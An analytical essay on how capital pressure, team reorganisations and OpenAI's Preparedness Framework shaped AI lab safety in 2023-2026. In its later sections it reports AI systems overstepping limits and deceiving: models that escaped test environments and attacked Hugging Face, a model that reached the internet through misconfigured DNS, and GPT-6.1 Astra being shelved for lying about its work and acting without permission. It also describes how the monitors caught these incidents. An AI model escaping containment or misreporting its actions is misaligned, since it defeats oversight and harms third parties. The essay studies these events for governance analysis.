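Anthropic has taken on similar pressure. It announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing (Anthropic, 2026), and in November it went public in the largest share offering on record. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that it sold $81 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock. Most of that went to Google and Nvidia, which also sell the computing power that Anthropic will spend much of the money on, so they gain as both shareholders and suppliers if Anthropic grows quickly.

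Much of Anthropic's computing spending is already under contract, while OpenAI's $856 billion is a plan. Yeni Şafak puts Anthropic's commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Adding contracts that it can cancel or has only planned brings the total to roughly $800 billion. An agreement with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That would be more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged $5.6 billion a month.

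Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while much of its infrastructure costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. The company also conceded that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. Earlier in the year, it had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

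Anthropic can afford a delay more easily than OpenAI, at least for now. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing, and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of about $10 billion.

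The founders have also limited what shareholders can demand. They jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticises this as leaving investors with no voice, but it also means that shareholders cannot remove a chief executive for delaying a launch. Shareholders can still sell their stock, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might discount it because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh its public purpose against their interests. Founder control also does not reduce what the company owes its suppliers.

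Thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal company. This is one commentator's interpretation, and a prospectus is unlikely to contain bold promises because lawyers write it to limit what investors can later complain about. The prospectus still shows how a listing may affect what a lab is willing to promise in public.

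### What capital can do for safety

A lab that cannot raise money has fewer chips and skilled people for safety testing. It may also be under more pressure to launch on schedule. A company with two years of cash can miss a launch date and still pay its bills, while one that has to close a funding round by the end of the month may badly need good news. Raising money relieves that pressure, but it returns when the company commits the money to data centres. The effect on safety depends on how much of the new money management leaves uncommitted and how much goes to the safety teams. Anthropic's stated uses for the proceeds from its listing are broad categories such as operating expenses, infrastructure and hiring. Safety work could fit into any of them, but the description doesn't set aside money for it.

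Outside money can also make risk harder to hide. American companies have to disclose material risks before they sell shares to the public, and a company that hides a safety problem and then has an accident can expect its shareholders to sue. Anthropic spent 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages on risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It admitted that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. It also told investors that it may become less able to measure how well its models follow human intentions, because they have become better at concealing their behaviour (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

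This discipline has gaps. Disclosure rules protect people who buy shares, and Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. A company can also disclose a danger without reducing it. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". Investors bought the shares despite the warnings, at a price above the range Anthropic had first proposed.

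Insurance probably encourages labs to prevent ordinary breaches and lawsuits more than the disasters that most worry safety teams. Insurers lose money when a client has an accident, and they can require safeguards before covering a client. But Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster is ten times or a thousand times larger than that.

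### Evidence that money changed a decision

The best evidence that commercial pressure shortened safety tests comes from before the 2026 handover. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed tests for catastrophic risks in its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that staff and outside testers were given days for assessments that used to take months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

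Each report relies on several unnamed sources. OpenAI's reply to the second is plausible, because a week of automated tests can cover more than a month of manual ones. But automated tests are less help with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, which people find by spending time with a model. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the shorter schedules. Competition matters to investors, but neither newspaper described an executive who cut a test short because of a funding round or a data-centre bill.

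The best-known complaint about computing power concerns the 20% share that OpenAI promised its superalignment team in 2023. The other links between money and safety decisions are inferred from timing. Altman gave up direct oversight of safety in the same message that announced his turn to fundraising and data centres, and Brockman made revenue the main target within days of reports that the funding round was struggling. Altman's message shows that he had less time for safety oversight, but neither event shows that anyone released a model that the safety team wanted to hold back.

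Some of OpenAI's actions in 2026 suggest that fundraising did not always override safety. It paused parts of its training and shelved the October release while it was trying to raise $30 billion. In December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would hold back any model it considered too capable to release yet, and that it had to be able to promise this to customers, regulators and governments, according to UDN's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*. Mint lists safety concerns among the reasons OpenAI moved its share listing to 2027, although Yeni Şafak says the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

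A company that cared only about money might have shown the same restraint as OpenAI did in the autumn. After the breach of Hugging Face in July, another public incident before the listing could easily have cost OpenAI more than the roughly $1 billion a month suggested by its revenue gap. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a model whose dangers outsiders were unlikely to notice.

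## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI dissolved or rearranged its safety teams at least five times. The teams did different work, and OpenAI seems to have ended some of it and given some to new people, though critics often present the changes as one long decline.

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work partly by how far off the danger was. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, the Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while the Superalignment team worked on making future superintelligent models safe.

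### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it explained that its methods for making a model follow human intentions relied on people to supervise the model, and that people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI model that could research this problem about as well as a person, then scale up the work with large amounts of computing power. The team would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI gave itself until July 2027.

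Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as calling this "not a small amount", and The New Yorker later estimated that the compute could be worth more than a billion dollars.

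The wording of the pledge left a lot open. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at what OpenAI had in July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the company's chips as it acquired more. OpenAI also pledged the compute to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, so it never strictly promised all of it to the Superalignment team. According to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), no one told the team how the 20% would be spread over the four years. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth.

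About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" chips between reviews. OpenAI routinely turned down Superalignment's requests for these, the sources said. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

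In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a figure for the shortfall in The New Yorker. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Both articles rely on unnamed people close to the team, and some of them may be the same people.

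A figure of 1% to 2% would fit the version of the pledge that left most of the compute for the fourth year. The New Yorker's sources also seem to have used the company's total compute as the base, rather than what it had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled since then, 1% to 2% of it would equal 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount. For the team to be getting even 5% of that amount, the total would have had to grow to between 2.5 and 5 times its July 2023 size.

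But Murati doesn't seem to have used this defense when Leike complained to her. According to The New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, at least one senior executive thought OpenAI would not keep the promise at all, which is worse than keeping it late.

### Why Superalignment ended

Few safety teams have seemed better placed to get what they needed, because Sutskever was a co-founder and sat on the board. In November 2023 he voted to fire Altman, then said he regretted it. He left the board when Altman returned and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute got worse after he left, and the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for its share.

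This supports the idea that a team's budget depends on who argues for it. However, another source told Kahn that the shortage existed from the beginning, when Sutskever still had all his influence, which would mean that even a powerful advocate was not enough to prevent it.

Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024 and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, summarised his complaint as being that a team that was supposed to be a check on the researchers developing the AI had too few resources and too little say over the company's work. More chips would have solved the lack of resources but not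 the lack of influence. Leike still thought the culture could change, and Goldman (2024) quotes him telling OpenAI's remaining employees that he was counting on them.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing models under development and do less theoretical work on controlling more powerful ones.

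That may have been a reasonable research decision. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw possible merit in no longer keeping the safety researchers "cloistered", but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. OpenAI's original announcement had said that researchers could study many of the problems on existing models, which is presumably easier alongside the people who build them. But OpenAI had also told the public that this problem needed a dedicated team and a fifth of its compute. Ten months later, the team no longer existed and had never received most of that compute.

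OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of disbanding its Superalignment team. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team "with the same charge", which is misleading. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days. Its four directors could recommend that someone continue Superalignment's research, but they would not do that research themselves.

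### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system about as smart as a person. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. According to Fortune (2024), he said that Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, would take over part of the work, but he did not say where the other staff would go.

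A chief economist can study how AI affects jobs, but he is unlikely to tell the chief executive that the company isn't ready for its own next model. Other teams may have taken over advising on readiness, or that work may have stopped.

Unlike a research team, an advisory team needs little compute, but it needs permission to say unwelcome things, sometimes in public. Fortune linked Brundage's departure to problems over the research he wanted to publish, and recalled that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

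The Mission Alignment team is harder to assess. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". He resigned in July.

Gizmodo wrote that Mission Alignment seemed to be Superalignment's successor, but the similar names are probably misleading. Superalignment tried to make AI models follow human intentions, while Mission Alignment was meant to keep the company to its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists Mission Alignment among dissolved safety teams, which is fair if safety covers the company's own conduct, but less so if it means testing and controlling models.

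Little is publicly known about what OpenAI promised the Mission Alignment team, how many people worked on it, or who took over its work. Its closure is therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the closure of the Superalignment team.

### Heidecke's departure and Chen's memo

The reorganisation of July 2026 affected the people who test and safeguard the models OpenAI sells. Johannes Heidecke joined the company as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to co-found the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, his work covered model alignment, training rewards based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities.

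Heidecke told staff in the second week of July that he was leaving. Chen wrote to them that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice-president of research and head of alignment to the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

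Chen gave a practical reason for the change. In the memo quoted by PYMNTS, he wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", which had made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work.

If a lab starts releasing a model every three months instead of every six, its testers have half as long for each one. Negotiating with another department for two weeks to get an early version would take too much of that time, so a shared manager would help. But shorter cycles leave less time to notice a mistake, which makes a second opinion from outside the research organisation more useful. Chen treated the pace as something the safety teams had to keep up with, although as head of research he presumably helped to set it. Nobody has reported whether the safety teams asked him to slow down.

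Glaese already led alignment, so she was not new to safety when OpenAI put her in charge of it. But she now runs both research and safety, which moves the conflict described by Holmstrom and Milgrom one level down, from Chen to Glaese, who is directly above the head of safety systems.

Heidecke's reasons for leaving are unclear. The reorganisation came before his departure, according to PYMNTS and aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, so he may have left because of it. He may also have already decided to leave before the reorganisation, and that decision could have prompted it.

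This was the third time in a little over two years that OpenAI had put safety work under a research lead, after Superalignment's dissolution almost 26 months earlier and the March 2026 handover, which put safety under Chen. Stan counted only two such moves, in less than two years. The first of the three involved only Superalignment's 25 or so people, while the two in 2026 involved a much larger part of the company's safety work.

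### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. Dylan Scandinaro had led the team since February 2026, when he joined from Anthropic.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to Dent's (2026) summary of that report, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, this was part of a restructuring, and senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

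An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. It called her "our head of safety", without the word "interim", although no outlet seems to have reported a permanent appointment.

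Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. She had repeated the newspaper's account in her article without asking OpenAI for comment, and a later update admitted that this was a mistake.

The two accounts agree that preparedness work continues and that different senior people are responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job. According to Adnkronos, Scandinaro also stayed and now concentrates on AI systems that can improve themselves, one of the three areas OpenAI named. Both accounts could describe the same organisation chart, with three specialists under Jain. OpenAI would say that these specialists and their staff are the team, whereas the Financial Times would say that the team no longer exists.

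It remains unclear whether anyone below Jain is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. Constantin argued that no single team now has a complete view of that risk. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does, but she also runs the rest of safety systems, while Scandinaro could give Preparedness his full attention.

This matters because dangers can combine. Suppose a model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and hiding what it is doing, but neither result is alarming alone. Two specialists might each approve the model when somebody who saw both results would object. The specialists might also demand different amounts of evidence before calling a risk severe. But a biologist who runs the biological tests doesn't have to explain them to a generalist first, and will probably notice sooner when a test has become too easy.

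OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by naming the person who combines the three assessments before a launch and saying whether the specialists share a budget and staff. If they do, "disbanded" was probably too strong, but if each specialist belongs to a different team with its own deadlines, the Financial Times was right in substance.

The report looked worse for OpenAI because the change came within weeks of its models' attack on Hugging Face. Chen had announced the wider merger just before the attack, so the merger can't have been a response to it. OpenAI could have divided Preparedness in response to the attack, but it could equally have done so as a later step in the merger.

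### Does this amount to a pattern?

The order of events differed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, Superalignment's leaders left before OpenAI dissolved the team, and Brundage left at the same time as AGI Readiness closed. Losing both heads of a 25-person team is an ordinary reason to merge it with other teams. In 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment about five months before Achiam resigned and reorganised the safety teams before Heidecke's exit became public, so vacant posts don't explain those decisions.

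General upheaval at OpenAI might explain the changes to its safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same summer as Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. One of its sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership. OpenAI also closed its video app and, in November, its separate robotics team. A company that reorganizes every few months will reorganize its safety teams too. To show that safety fared worse than other departments, we would need to know how often OpenAI broke up research or product teams of a similar size, and nobody has published a count.

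Still, the best-documented moves have all gone in the same direction. OpenAI put safety teams under people who also build models in May 2024, March 2026 and July 2026, and there are no reports of it moving a team the other way. Random reshuffling would probably have produced at least one such move, so the pattern looks deliberate. It also fits Chen's public case for integration.

A deliberate policy of integration differs from a decision to do less safety work because it redistributes the work to other people instead of ending it. By either side's account, Heidecke's teams and Preparedness were redistributed. Superalignment is a mixed case, because its researchers kept their jobs and OpenAI still had a head of alignment in 2026, but the four-year programme with its own compute ended. AGI Readiness is closest to a closure, since only part of its work has a known new owner.

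OpenAI may also have become less interested in the most extreme dangers. When The New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The reply is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers work on, but less than three years earlier, the company had justified Superalignment by warning of human extinction.

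### What staff, compute and veto figures would show

Moving safety researchers to other teams can hide a cut in safety work. If 25 researchers move and each spends 60% of their time on their old work, the company loses the equivalent of ten full-time safety researchers even though nobody has left. A useful headcount would therefore measure hours spent on safety rather than job titles.

The best public estimate of the departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He was counting partly from outside the company and used his own judgement about who belonged in the group. He described people "sort of individually giving up", rather than a purge, as the company turned towards products.

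Departures continued. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported Rosie Campbell's exit and noted that people who left often cited changes in the company's culture and too little investment in safety. In autumn 2026, David Robinson resigned over similar concerns after OpenAI fired three researchers it accused of leaking confidential information. These accounts don't show how many people OpenAI hired to replace the people who left.

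A safety team could grow and still fall behind. If it went from 40 to 60 people while the number of major models it tested each year rose from four to twelve, the number of people per model would fall from ten to five. Given what Chen wrote about the pace of training, the number of staff per release would be more informative than the total.

A safety team's compute should be measured both as a share of the company's total and as an absolute amount. If the team's chips triple while the company's increase tenfold, a 2% share drops to 0.6%, although the team can run three times as many tests. The falling share would suggest that safety has become less of a priority. Whether the tests are good enough depends on the absolute amount of compute and on how much testing each new model needs.

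OpenAI should already have most of the relevant data, because it sets compute budgets every quarter and someone has to approve or reject each flex request. The rejected requests may be the most useful record, since they show how much compute the team thought it needed. A rise in rejections after March or July 2026 would be good evidence that the new reporting lines had left the safety teams with fewer resources. No such figures have been published for the period since Superalignment closed.

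Data on vetoes would come closest to the count Aghion and Tirole suggested for measuring real authority. OpenAI could publish how often safety staff asked for a delay or stronger safeguards, how often they got them, and who overruled them when they didn't. The release it shelved in autumn 2026 shows that bad test results could still stop a launch after the merger, but not whether safety staff had asked for the release to be shelved or executives decided on their own.

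## Who decides whether a model is trained, used or released

OpenAI publishes rules about who decides whether to launch a model, but not how often its safety staff get a launch delayed. The main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

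OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

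### From test results to a recommendation

Suppose OpenAI wants to launch a model that may have reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, perhaps because it can attack reasonably well-defended networks from start to finish. Testers run automated evaluations with warning scores that OpenAI has set in advance. They are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, as an attacker would. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for a "deep dive" such as a test by outside experts.

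Chen has the most influence at this stage because he oversees both the model's developers and its testers. The framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for providing resources for the tests but doesn't set a minimum amount.

If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't put a number on that, which leaves a lot to the judgement of staff whose managers need the model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misaligned models used inside the company but argued that, without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment".

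Some of those managers may work for Brockman, because the report covers security controls. It is unclear whether he remained in charge of security after he permanently took over the ChatGPT business in July 2026. If he did, he supervises the people who certify a model's security while he waits to sell that model.

The SAG then reviews both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower launch. OpenAI wants the SAG's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, as long as it says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays stricter than the other company.

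### Who may overrule whom

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises, while "OpenAI Leadership", defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them", makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can decide "without the SAG's participation", and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it can't block a launch by withholding its advice.

Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. Sandhini Agarwal led the group in 2025 and has since left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It is not publicly clear who leads it now.

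An advisory group can still make a warning awkward to ignore. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group therefore leaves a record that colleagues can read.

The words "or a person designated by them" have mattered more since March 2026. Altman could hand the final decision to Chen or Brockman without amending the framework. The person accepting the remaining risk would then be someone who needs the model, and he may have appointed the people advising him. It is not public whether Altman has designated anyone.

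The board has authority over leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee "can review decisions" and demand reports, and "the Board may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". But the framework doesn't require the committee to review a model before launch, so directors may have to reverse a decision that management has already made, perhaps when customers are already using the model.

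### The overdue revision

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. It did not update the framework in time. It announced a revision on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when it already suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached Critical. It confirmed this two weeks later. OpenAI listed no new framework among its safety announcements between 7 October and 9 November.

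The delay left the rules incomplete. Appendices to the 2025 text describe in some detail what safeguards and security would meet the High standard. For Critical, OpenAI had only instructed itself to "halt further development" until it had specified a standard.

### Three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) applies the three lines of defence model, which banks use to manage risk, to AI companies. Research and product teams form the first line because they create the risks and have to manage them day to day. Risk and compliance staff form the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is doing their job and reports to the board instead of to management.

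In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An auditor at OpenAI might take the last ten launches, compare each Capabilities Report with the raw test logs, and count how often leadership rejected the SAG's advice, all without having to decide whether any of the models was safe.

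Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is especially serious at an AI lab, because few people can tell whether a test for deception is any good, and many of them already work for the teams an auditor would check.

OpenAI's bodies fit the model roughly as follows.

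| Line | Task | Closest match at OpenAI | Who is above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take risks and manage them | Research and product teams; safety staff who build safeguards | Chen for research and safety; Brockman for products |
| Second | Monitor and challenge | Safety staff who test models; the SAG | Chen for the testers; the chief executive or his designee for the SAG |
| Third | Audit the others for the board | None publicly known for safety decisions | Ideally the board |

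The testers share two bosses, Glaese and Chen, with the researchers whose models they test. The SAG is slightly more independent because its members come from several departments, but they are still managers advising other managers.

The framework calls for outside auditors to check security controls regularly, but it contains no internal audit of safety decisions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with access to its models and staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the research organisation METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. This is valuable, and outsiders may be harder to capture than employees. But the assessors will examine models and safeguards,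 whereas an internal auditor would also examine whether executives listened to warnings.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the Critical rules to Astra. After a few days of internal evaluations, it concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

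Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to stop work on Astra until it had written a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused only the activities that failed to meet its new, stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. By 18 August, some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

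OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, the finding was still preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out, although some later press reports treated it as final. Second, the instruction to halt applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which the new requirements may have done. But the second defence relies on a standard for ending the halt that OpenAI wrote itself while it was waiting to finish the model, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside management to approve such a standard.

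OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the first release. We can't tell how much of that was delay, since OpenAI had not announced a launch date, but a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The tests on Astra worked before any known incident involving the model. But OpenAI ran them weeks after another of its models had attacked Hugging Face, when everyone at the company had reason to take the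 results seriously.

### The training pauses

OpenAI also stopped work on models that were far from release. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

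OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, and would wait "as long as it takes to get there". This is good evidence for Chen's side of the argument about integration, because an executive inside research told researchers to wait.

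It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's controls work before something goes wrong. The company told reporters that the measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but its announcement lists that attack first among the developments that made them urgent. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other model use that involved tools.

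OpenAI later replayed records of the attack through its expanded monitoring. The new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and an attack is easier to catch once it has been studied. Still, the margin was more than 30 hours, so even a much slower monitor might have raised the alarm in time.

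OpenAI has also changed how it responds to the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to find an executive first. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas in the case of the space shuttle Columbia, engineers in effect had to prove danger before managers would act. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so it will compete with the push to use more chips to earn revenue.

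A second breach, on 20 September, tested the new system. A model in training exploited misconfigured DNS, the internet's address system, to reach the live internet and contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for about 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

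Containment failed in September. In August OpenAI had described network controls that should prevent a single compromise from opening a path to the internet, but it was still putting them in place. The pause again followed an incident, but this time OpenAI's own monitor caught the problem while the run was still under way.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard, not whether they delay for a fixed period. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". They are judging different things, since a company can fix its test environments during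 a two-week pause even if the pause does nothing about the pace of the industry.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No outside accident involving this model is known to have forced the decision, which makes it the best evidence that safety tests can stop a commercial product. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

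OpenAI told the newspaper that this was separate from the training pause the week before, but the pause was recent enough that it could have made executives more cautious.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. Altman presented the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI also had less to lose than usual, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. By 26 October it had published a safety report for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

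A harder test would be a model that customers love but that poses a risk mainly to other people, such as one that is honest, obedient and excellent at designing pathogens. No public case from 2026 shows OpenAI refusing outright to sell such a model. In the closest case, Astra, OpenAI restricted the dangerous capability and sold the rest.

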